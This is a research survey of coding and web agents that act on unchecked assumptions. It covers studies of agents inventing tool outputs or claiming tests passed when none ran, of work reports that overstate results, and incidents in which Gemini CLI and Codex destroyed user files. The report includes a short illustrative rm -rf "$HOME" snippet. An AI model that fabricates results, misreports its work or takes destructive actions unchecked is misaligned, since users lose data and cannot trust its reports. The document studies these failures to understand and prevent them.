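WebDreamer and R-WoM achieved gains on web tasks by simulating with much less accurate predictors. A likely reason is that their programs make most of the decisions that Qian and colleagues left to the agent. WebDreamer, for example, can't simulate the same click ten times or fail to act, and its simulations don't use up real actions. This explanation is untested, since the tasks and models also differ, but it suggests that a fixed procedure can matter as much as an accurate simulator.

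Some of the difficulties in games should be milder in text. A coding agent, for example, doesn't have to work out from a picture which cube the arm has lifted. But a web agent's simulator is usually a language model, and Mei and colleagues point out that these can hallucinate. The agent then has to judge whether a prediction is true as well as decide what to do about it, whereas an agent with an exact simulator only has to decide what to do.

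The experiment's failure rates shouldn't be applied to coding agents, because its newest model was GPT-5, it included no Claude or Gemini models, and its episodes were far shorter than many software tasks. The closest thing to an exact simulator in programming is a separate copy of the project in which an agent can run its changes. Coding agents routinely run tests, so they may be less reluctant to use such a copy than the agents in the experiment were to use their simulator. They could still test only the repair they already favour, or misread the output.

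## False assumptions found in recorded agent runs

Coding agents often learn that an unchecked assumption was false only when they get an error message. Shan and colleagues searched 4,398 recorded runs for such mistakes and found that 9,595 of the 120,801 tool calls, about one in thirteen, had at least one false precondition.

### Screening, labelling and the models behind the runs

The runs come from a public collection of 80,036 attempts to resolve issues, such as bugs, reported in Python projects. All used SWE-agent, an open-source harness for software tasks. Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run per issue, which left 3,560 failed runs and 838 successful ones.

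The researchers used fixed rules to find commands that had ended in a relevant error, and separately collected error messages from SWE-agent's file editor, which rejects a request to open a missing file, for example. Two researchers then independently examined each candidate, looking at the run's history and the exact state of the project at the time of the call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 4,715 faulty calls among the command errors and 4,880 among the editor errors.

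Shan and colleagues don't name the models, but Nebius, the cloud company that published the runs in 2024, describes them in *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. Nebius used various open-weight models, and in later rounds mostly versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B that it had fine-tuned on earlier runs. One model trained on this data resolved 19.2% of a 50-issue sample from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents, so these agents were far weaker than those of late 2026. Nebius also varied the sampling temperature up to 1.2, and high temperatures make a model's choices more random, which may have added mistakes.

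### How common the faulty calls were and what they cost

At least one faulty call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Among these runs, the failed ones averaged 5.3 faulty calls and the successful ones averaged 3.1.

Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes to measure how many steps and tokens agents use to recover from faulty calls. An episode starts with a faulty call and ends when the agent successfully runs the intended command with the right name or path. They left out editor errors because agents rarely repeat the same editor command. The agent recovered in 1,120 episodes, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. That is about 7,500 tokens per step, presumably mostly earlier context that the model rereads at each step.

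Shan and colleagues describe the other 30.3% both as never retried and as never successfully retried. The second description would include episodes where the agent tried again and failed. In this 30.3%, the agents carried on for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task. The abandoned command may not have caused the failure, since an agent can sensibly give up on a script that it wrote only to reproduce a bug.

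Given these step counts, guessing was often reasonable. If listing a folder takes one step and a wrong guess wastes three, checking first saves steps on average only when the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. About 8% of all calls were faulty. The risk for a real guess was higher, since many calls involve no guess, and some wrong guesses wasted far more than three steps. But an agent that checked everything first would probably have wasted more steps than it saved. StateMirror, Shan and colleagues' program, tests preconditions before a call runs without using any agent steps, so checking can be worthwhile even when a guess is unlikely to be wrong.

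### What the agents got wrong

Nearly all the faulty calls fall into three groups.

| False assumption about | Share | Example | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and paths | 43.3% | `python reproduce.py` | The current folder contains no such script |
| Python modules and names | 41.9% | `from dvc import DVC` | The `dvc` package exists but doesn't export `DVC` |
| Tool formats and editor state | 14.7% | `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` | The agent wants lines 100 to 1200, but the tool looks for a file named `100` |

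Most of the first group involve paths given to the editor, and most of the second involve missing modules or packages. Mistakes about a tool's format are less common but more persistent. All 1,220 come from 101 runs, about 12 per run, compared with 3 or 4 per run for missing modules. An agent that misunderstands a tool apparently tends to keep misusing it despite the error messages.

These proportions depend on the harness, since SWE-agent's own editor revealed half of the faulty calls. Shan and colleagues later collected 1,401 faulty calls from failed runs by four coding agents. Of these, 73% involved Python modules and names, 22% involved files and paths, and under 4% involved tool formats. They selected those calls differently, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

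### Why the gap between failed and successful runs doesn't prove cause

False assumptions may not have made the runs fail, because a rough calculation suggests that run length alone could explain why they were more common in failed runs. Failed runs averaged about 30 tool calls, compared with 16 for successful runs, and so had more chances to go wrong. The successful runs' rate of 32.3% over 16 calls corresponds to a 2.4% chance per call of a first faulty call. At that rate, about 52% of runs with 30 calls would contain one, which is more than the 46.6% that Shan and colleagues found in failed runs. This calculation ignores differences in length within each group.

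Faulty calls made up 8.2% of all calls in failed runs, compared with 6.2% in successful runs. The direction of cause is unclear, because an agent that is stuck for another reason may start guessing file names.

Hard tasks could also produce more faulty calls and more failures. Shan and colleagues found the same pattern among issues that had both a failed and a successful run, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. But the two runs on an issue may come from different models, and a weaker model could make more faulty calls and also fail for unrelated reasons. In Nebius's full collection, only 40% of failed runs ever opened a file that needed changing, compared with 83% of successful runs, so many failed agents were looking in the wrong place, whether or not they also mistyped a path.

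In a trial of StateMirror, blocking faulty calls before they ran saved time and tokens but did not increase the number of tasks solved.

### Failed steps that agents treat as done

Agents can also overlook a failed step and continue as if it had worked. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in several kinds of agent. In its web example, a page loads slowly behind a pop-up, and the agent believes it has reached Mark Johnson's profile. The site is still showing a different user, mike_chen, so the agent's next actions affect the wrong profile. In its shell example, the system refuses a command because the agent lacks permission. The agent misses the error and issues further commands that depend on the refused one. Some of the paper's examples were constructed to illustrate known patterns, so these two may not come from real runs.

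For the quantitative part, Wang, Bai and colleagues took tasks that were solvable in their short form and made them longer, either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected 3,132 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, although one figure caption names older models. A language model then sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven classes:

- environment: the surroundings change, or the agent doesn't notice what its action did
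- instruction: the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it
- false assumption: the agent relies on something it hasn't checked
- planning error: the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order
- catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its context
- memory limitation: the information has dropped out of the context
- history error accumulation: the agent carries an early mistake forward

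| Setting | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other large classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Database | 53 | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Simulated robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | – |

The study does not report how often agents carried on as if a failed step had succeeded. The class that fits best, history error accumulation, contains 0.1% of the operating-system failures, or about one run, and none of the other failures. But an agent that overlooks a failed command also fits the environment class, which includes slow networks and pop-ups. Under the published rule for labelling example runs, the first check is whether an action had no effect, and any run where this happened goes in the environment class. If the language model followed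 a similar order when labelling failures, history error accumulation would be nearly empty however common the behaviour was.

Each failed run also appears to be counted in only one class, so some runs counted as planning errors may include an overlooked failure. In operating-system tasks, the true rate of overlooked failures could be anywhere from close to zero to more than 17%. The rate probably differs between models, since the environment class accounts for 44.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in those tasks.

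The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's labels matched a human annotator's more closely (0.84), but that comparison relies on one person's judgement.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which benchmarks agents in business software, also does not count false assumptions separately. It attributes 79.9% of failures on average to errors in using tools. This category includes agents that continue as if an action had worked, along with every other failure to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup.

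### Newer models at the command line

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart from that year to Shan and colleagues' audit, but it covers stronger models and doesn't depend on error messages. It analysed 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks. The runs combined three harnesses with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an account of what went wrong. Two people then read the whole run and judged which error was decisive, meaning that in hindsight it determined the failure.

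The most common decisive error, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. Lack of knowledge came next at 24.0%, followed by ignoring a stated requirement at 14.9%. The 30.7% is not evidence of progress from Shan and colleagues' 46.6%, because it counts only the error that made a run fail, while their figure counts runs with any faulty call, even a harmless one.

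In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. It ran a single command to search for the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 assumed it had worked. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the command leaves the agent in its starting folder and shows no error. GPT-5 then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first visible sign came 21 steps later, when Git, the version-control program, reported that the folder was not a repository. Printing the current folder right after this command would have exposed the mistake.

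Such long delays were common. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from an error message. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error message that `sudo` was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else.

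In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends on acting on the signal. The comparison is partly circular, because they define the point of no return as the moment after which no correction worked. In failed runs, that point came a median of one step after the decisive error, which left little time to respond.

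Faulty calls may have become rarer, but the evidence is indirect. When Shan and colleagues ran SWE-agent with Qwen3.8, a model from August 2026, StateMirror flagged 79 of 475 runs, or 17%. When they audited the older runs manually, they found faulty calls in 44%. StateMirror misses some faulty calls, and the tasks differ, which may explain part of the drop.

### Assumptions that raise no error

Searching error messages won't find false assumptions that let the program run. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, looked for these in the reasoning that models wrote before acting, using 400 runs by four open-weight models on 100 difficult software tasks. A language model extracted 76,537 checkable claims, about 191 per run, and an agent compared each one with the original code and the documentation of the libraries it used. The agent judged 11.2% of the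 claims false. People confirmed 86.3% of a sample of those judgements, which gives an estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were false.

Only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims referred to something that didn't exist or to the wrong object, the kind of mistake most likely to make a command fail. Over half named the right object but misstated what it does. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to a program's settings for Redis, a data store, and claimed the program would call it when loading the settings. The loader checks only the top-level sections of the settings, so it never called the method, and the program went on accepting invalid values without showing an error. If these proportions hold more widely, an audit like Shan and colleagues' misses most false assumptions.

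The models were better at reading the task than at predicting the effect of their own changes. Before the adjustment for wrong judgements, 5.5% of claims about the requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims that a particular fix would work. Claims about fixes are the closest of the three to predictions of outcomes.

Newer models did not make fewer false claims. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more than the older DeepSeek-V3.2 because it reasoned at greater length, although it solved 64 of the 100 tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 43. Runs could succeed despite false claims, and 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one. Sometimes the final code didn't depend on the claim. In other cases the agent discovered the mistake in time to correct it, as when Qwen3.8 assumed that a library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal and then saw its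 own test fail.

Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested whether false claims caused failures. They worked back from the defects in 188 failed patches and found relevant false claims in 127 of them, with 182 such claims in total. They then replayed each run to just before submission and sent the agent a message correcting one claim. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, but only 11.5% of the corrections led to a solved task, partly because other defects remained.

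This is much better evidence of cause than comparing failed runs with successful ones. It isn't conclusive, because a message that explains how the code really works also points the agent to the defect. The agent might have fixed the defect even if the false claim hadn't caused it. Comparing these messages with ones that point to the defect without mentioning the claim would help separate the effect of correcting the claim from the effect of pointing to the defect.

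### What the model believed

Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model assumed, because it may not reflect the computation that produced an action, and most commercial models don't show it in full. In 61 of the 188 failed patches, Wang, Huang and colleagues found no false claim linked to a defect. Some of those defects arose during editing. For example, one agent wrote a patch by hand and declared 77 lines when there were 81, which cut off the end of a file.

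It is even harder to tell what an agent believed from its actions alone. Shan and colleagues' definition compares a call with the state of the project, so it doesn't require the agent to have believed anything. If `reproduce.py` doesn't exist, an agent that is certain it does and one that runs it to find out make the same call and get the same error.

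## Experiments on tool results that agents invent or accept unchecked

An experimenter who controls the tools knows whether each one ran and what it returned, so experiments can detect invented results that recorded runs leave in doubt. Gurram tested 13 models on simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, and checked their answers with a program rather than relying on the judgment of a person or another model. The program works out what the correct tool calls would have returned. It checks that the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, that any changes took effect, and that every temperature, price or date in the answer matches those results.

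Depending on the model, agents reported a tool result without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs.

### Answers that arrive before the tool runs

Most of these invented results came from the way Gurram's harness ended a run. The harness used no stop sequence to interrupt the model, so a model could write a tool request after "Action:" and then a made-up result after "Final Answer:". The harness then accepted the answer without running the tool.

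The nine commercial models called no tool in 469 of 1,350 runs. In 462 of those runs, the model wrote an action and a final answer together. Some of these answers were refusals or blank templates, so not all of them contained an invented result. The table shows nine of the 13 models.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with an invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 42.5% |
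| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram identified invented results with a fixed rule that missed about a third of the cases a model-based judge flagged. Using the judge, the rate for Gemini-2.0-Flash was 65.5%.

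These rates apply only to models run in one harness. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% when it used native function calling, an interface that keeps tool calls separate from ordinary text. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the percentages are also a poor guide to current agents. Simulating the tools seems to matter less. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, invented results appeared in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

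### The same fault in released software

The bug report *Agent does not actually invoke tools*, by redvelvets, describes the same fault in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. redvelvets asked an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B to research AI in healthcare. The model wrote three web searches, three sets of search results and a finished report in a single response, and the search tool never ran.

In *Fix Issue #3154*, another developer, qizwiz (2025), traced the problem to the code that reads the model's response. That code stopped as soon as it found "Final Answer:", without checking whether the response also contained an action. The proposed fix adds nine lines that reject any response containing both.

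An automated reviewer found two problems with the fix. Another part of CrewAI would catch the resulting error and return the model's text as the answer anyway, so the check would have no effect in normal use. The check would also reject a legitimate tool call whose input included the words "Final Answer:".

A stop sequence prevents one way of inventing tool results by ending the model's output before it writes the result itself. In LangChain's older agents, the sequence is a line break followed by "Observation:", according to Supermodel, a site that documents source code. A later LangChain patch, *add stop for various non-openai agents*, extended this protection to several more agents.

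The stop sequence doesn't help if the model goes straight from the action to the final answer, because the word "Observation:" never appears. Gurram suggests rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run, which catches both skipped and invented observations. The harness also has to discard the rejected text, since an invented result that stays in the context can mislead the model later.

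Native function calling avoids the problem differently. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain's newer agents, a run ends only when the model sends a message without a tool call, so an answer written alongside a tool call doesn't end it.

### Models whose tools are missing

Newer models can also invent tool results, at least when their tools are missing. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) built an assistant for metal 3D printing that predicts how laser power and speed affect defects. They then removed the tools from Claude Opus 4.5 but kept the system prompt, which instructed it to use tools for every number.

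In 80.4% of 725 runs, Claude wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text. In 62.9% of all runs it stopped there, so a user would have received a block of code and no answer. In the other 17.5% of all runs it also wrote a fake result and reported the numbers as real, in one case with a confidence interval. It never told the user that its tools were missing.

The prompt probably encouraged this behaviour. With a neutral prompt, Claude wrote no fake tool calls, but when asked for the prediction model's output, it still gave a prediction or recommendation in 90% of its answers. Only 5% presented this as the output of a model or database, so most were unsupported estimates rather than invented tool results.

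When the tools worked, Claude reported their results accurately. In all 385 runs where its answer included a predicted amount of spatter (metal thrown off by the laser), the figure matched the tool's output. But Claude sometimes filled in a fact that the tool had left out. If a user asked for a laser power or speed outside the supported range, the tool replaced it with the nearest allowed value but didn't give the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, Claude stated the wrong range. After Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani added the range to the tool's output, all 50 answers gave it correctly.

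### Real results from the wrong request

An agent can also fail by trusting a real result that doesn't answer its question. Gurram tested this by running the same model on the same task twice and altering one argument of its first tool call in the second run. For example, the agent requests the weather in London, but the harness changes the city to Manchester before running the tool. The altered request is still valid, so the tool returns real data without an error. The agent can recover only by noticing that the result doesn't match its request and trying again.

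Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the 376 pairs where the agent ran at least one tool after the alteration and none of its calls failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The second comparison is weaker evidence that the alteration caused the increase, because it selects pairs by what happened after the alteration.

Of the 516 tasks that agents solved without the alteration, they failed 286 with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the failures, since in 47 other tasks the agent gave a wrong answer only in the unaltered run.

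The error rate was high even without any alteration, partly because the harness didn't specify which arguments each tool accepts. When Gurram supplied this information in a separate run, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

A panel of three model-based judges almost missed the effect of the altered argument, estimating an increase in errors of only 2.5 percentage points. The judges compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references described the task instead of giving the correct values. One was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which can't be used to check a temperature. The panel also marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong in both conditions, which made a difference between them hard to detect. An earlier version of Gurram's paper relied on these judges and put the effect at 3.4 points.

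Poor scoring can also make a model that skips its tools look good. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when a simple program searched its answers for words from the reference, but only 5.6% when Gurram's program checked the values. The model also appeared to withstand altered arguments, because it made so few tool calls that there was rarely an argument to alter.

### Faults in real files, databases and servers

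Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had a known answer, and the researchers made one tool call go wrong in each run. Some faults were temporary, so a second attempt had a 50% chance of success. Others were permanent, but every task had another route to the answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones. It classified a run as correct if the agent found the right answer by any route, as invention if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, and as honest failure if the agent gave no result. Of 2,100 runs, 45.6% were correct, 17.3% were inventions and 37.1% were honest failures.

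| Fault | Correct | Invention | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
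| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

"Honest failure" is a generous label because it includes runs in which the agent gave no answer. The invention rate may include mistakes that the agents would have made even without a fault. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults, but they don't report how often the answers in those runs were wrong.

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often (67.6% and 62.9%), but DeepSeek-V4 invented an answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. The two older Llama models were correct much less often and invented answers in 18.7% and 25.9% of runs.

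### Why half a table does more harm than a refusal

In one task, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but a faulty read returned only half of the rows. The read produced no error, and the rows it returned looked normal. The agent added those rows correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

The agent assumed without checking that the table was complete. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, although the agent did not make up the rows or the sum. Their 17.3% figure therefore combines invented results with wrong conclusions from incomplete data.

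When the system denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure, partly because the agent had an error message and no rows to add. The rate was also high because the experiment blocked agents from changing a file's permissions, so they could rarely solve these tasks. Without the block, DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 81.9% of these runs, up from 9.7%.

Comparing only the runs without a correct answer accounts for this difference in difficulty. Among those runs, agents invented information in about 63% of cases when the data was partial and 16% when the system denied permission.

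A further experiment by Kaynar and colleagues provides better evidence that the content of the reply matters, because it kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only the reply. Agents invented information in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty but valid result, and 16.0% when it returned a refusal.

Agents rarely questioned partial or malformed data. In 91% of the runs with one of these faults, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped much, because the faults were permanent and the call would have returned bad data again. The agent had to check the data another way, such as by counting the rows with a different tool.

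In some of the partial-data runs, the agent had no sign of the fault. For web requests, the fault apparently changed the numbers in the reply instead of removing rows. In 84 of the 307 runs with the partial-data fault, it had no effect because there was nothing to cut or change. The 38.3% therefore probably understates how often agents went wrong when the data really was incomplete.

Sethi and colleagues found a similar contrast between visible and hidden failures in a simpler test, in which the agent needed a single value from a tool. When the tool reported an error, Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest answer under their main prompt. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the rate of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% to 45.3%, depending on what the tool returned, and was highest when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. Dishonest answers included those that presented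 the unusable text as the value, which many users would notice, and those that blamed a made-up policy.

Truncated data produced the lowest of those rates, 3.5%, although partial data was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, which left the model with no number to report, whereas a model can still calculate a believable total from half a revenue table.

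Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. With CrewAI's prompt, 24.7% of answers were dishonest, compared with 14.1% with the study's main prompt, although the two tests used slightly different procedures.

Reasoning in writing before each action seems to help agents detect bad data. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the invention rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With partial data, the invention rate rose from 38% to 52%. Without the reasoning step, agents reported their failures less often.

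An instruction never to make up a value lowered the overall invention rate to 13.7%. It did not help with partial data, where the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. An agent that treats partial data as complete has no cue that the instruction applies. A monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested also helped least with partial data, because the agent's wrong total matched the rows it had received.

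Visible errors still make agents less successful, even if they lead to fewer false answers. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the first tool call fail with errors such as timeouts, and accuracy fell by roughly 30% across 21 mostly small models.

### Coding agents' claims about their tests

Researchers can use a command log to catch false claims like that of the coding agent that reported "12 passed" without running any tests. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, checked 14 combinations of model and harness this way, with 18 runs each. Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing about the work. Five Gemini CLI runs and two Claude Code runs met one of these criteria, while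 most combinations had no such runs.

These numbers are small, and Parikh counts the three behaviours together, so it isn't clear how many runs involved an invented test result. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that two of the products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 task steps where its author could read the tool calls. In those steps, neither agent could have been describing tests that never ran, though either could still have misreported the results.

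An agent may also test one version of its code and deliver another. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared their final reports with the record of their work. In four cases, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both development cases, but it delivered a file that differed from every version it had run. The earlier results may have been real, but the agent assumed without checking that they still held after its last edit.

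An agent can also run the final version, see every test pass and still fail the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of submissions that missed the request came after local tests had passed. In a smaller sample, there were 184 failures in which the agent's final test run passed and the agent claimed success. About half of those runs used the project's own test suite, not only tests the agent had written.

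Reports from everyday work also mix real checks with unsupported conclusions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This figure covers much more than invented results, including wrong explanations and claims that went further than the evidence.

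Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, and 3.8% misreported what the agent had done. Because a user had to notice each problem first, the sample probably underrepresents errors that are hard to spot, such as a false claim about a test that nobody repeated.

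In one case, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files the program had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent treated this line as the full result and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

In another case, a plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

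## Incidents and developers' reports on systems in use

In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost a user's files after trying to move them into a folder that apparently did not exist. The user, Anuraag Gupta, is a product lead at the security firm Cyware and does not work as a developer. He published an analysis and a record of the session, and later confirmed his account to Mashable (*Google Gemini deletes user’s code*, 2025). The case is unusually well documented, but nobody has established exactly how the files disappeared.

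### The Gemini CLI session

Gupta was comparing Gemini CLI with Anthropic's Claude Code and had a folder of test projects on his desktop. He asked Gemini to rename that folder and move its contents into a new one called `anuraag_xyz project`. In the commands below, `..` means the folder one level up, here the desktop.

| Step | Action | What the agent assumed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rename the folder it was working in | – | It reported that it couldn't, and proposed creating a new folder |
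| 2 | Create the new folder with `mkdir` | The folder now exists | Gupta later found no such folder on his desktop |
| 3 | `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files are in the new folder | Only subfolders remained in the old one |
| 4 | Move the subfolders one by one | They are in the new folder too | The old folder was empty |
| 5 | Undo the moves at Gupta's request | It can move everything back | It couldn't find the files |

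Everything after step 2 depended on a precondition that the agent never checked. Gupta attributes the loss to how Windows handles `move`, which puts the file in the destination folder if that folder exists, but renames the file if nothing with the destination's name exists. If the folder didn't exist, moving `a.txt` would produce a file called `anuraag_xyz project`, moving `b.txt` would overwrite it, and so on until only the last file was left.

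Listing the desktop after step 2 would have shown that the new folder was missing, before the agent had moved anything. However, the agent repeatedly told Gupta that it could see only inside the project folder. If that limit also applied to its shell commands, the listing would have failed, but being unable to look inside a folder is a good reason not to move someone's only copy of their files there.

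### What the record supports

Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help write the technical analysis. He asked experts to correct it, and several people tried in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. One commenter, layer8, wrote that when the destination folder is missing, `move` with a wildcard stops with an error about moving multiple files to a single file, rather than overwriting one file repeatedly. Another claimed that the same command creates the missing folder. Others could not find the behaviour Gupta described on the Microsoft page he cited.

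A commenter called clippyplz noted that, if the overwriting theory is correct, a file named `anuraag_xyz project` should have remained on the desktop, but the session's output shows none. Some commenters suspected that `mkdir` failed because the desktop was outside the area where Gemini CLI allowed changes. That could explain the missing folder, but not where the files went.

News reports mostly repeated the overwriting theory as fact. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), for example, presents it as the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, however, describes the sequence only as having "allegedly" happened.

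The model's explanation adds little evidence. After failing to find the files, it wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread its later moves as successful. This was a guess based on the missing folder and the same session record that Gupta had. The model also wrote that the files had gone to an unknown location, whereas Gupta's theory is that they overwrote one another.

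Commenters disagreed about whether such explanations are worth asking for. One argued that if a user invents a history and asks a model why it acted that way, the model will give a plausible reason for things it never did. Another replied that a model can at least read a long log quickly and suggest where to look. Both points are reasonable, and they support treating the explanation as a lead to check against the log.

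Gupta filed a bug report with Google. The company did not answer Mashable's request for comment before publication, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* mentions urgent patches from Google, but it combines Gupta's case with a separate security flaw, so the patches aren't evidence that Google responded to him.

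A user of the coding tool Cursor reported a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming script for the shell bash, but the computer ran it in zsh. The two shells store the text matched by a search pattern in different variables, so the script probably gave many files the same new name, and each renamed file overwrote the one before it. The agent did not check for duplicate names before running the script, which could have prevented the loss. It also did not count the files afterwards, which would have revealed the loss but not prevented it.

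### Codex and the home folder

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and users of its coding agent Codex soon reported deleted files. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) recounts two of these reports. The investor Matt Shumer wrote that the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that it had deleted his entire production database.

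Willison (2026) quotes a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, about "a handful" of reports that OpenAI had investigated. In the most common case, the model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

Redefining `$HOME` can be sensible, because many programs keep their settings in the home folder and a test can damage them. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but an invented example shows how the method can go wrong:

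```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

If all three lines run in one shell session, the last line deletes the temporary folder. If the harness starts a new session for each line, the change to `$HOME` is lost after the first line, and the last line deletes the files in the user's real home directory. An agent that writes the third line without first printing `$HOME` is assuming that its earlier command is still in effect.

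The mistake was more dangerous because Codex was in full-access mode, had no sandbox to limit which files a command could change, and was running with auto review off. Auto review checks for high-risk actions such as this one and rejects them. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions should not happen even with these protections off. OpenAI planned to change the model's standing instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards to the harness.

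This explanation fits Shumer's report better than Lemos's. A production database usually runs on a separate server, so deleting a home folder wouldn't normally destroy it.

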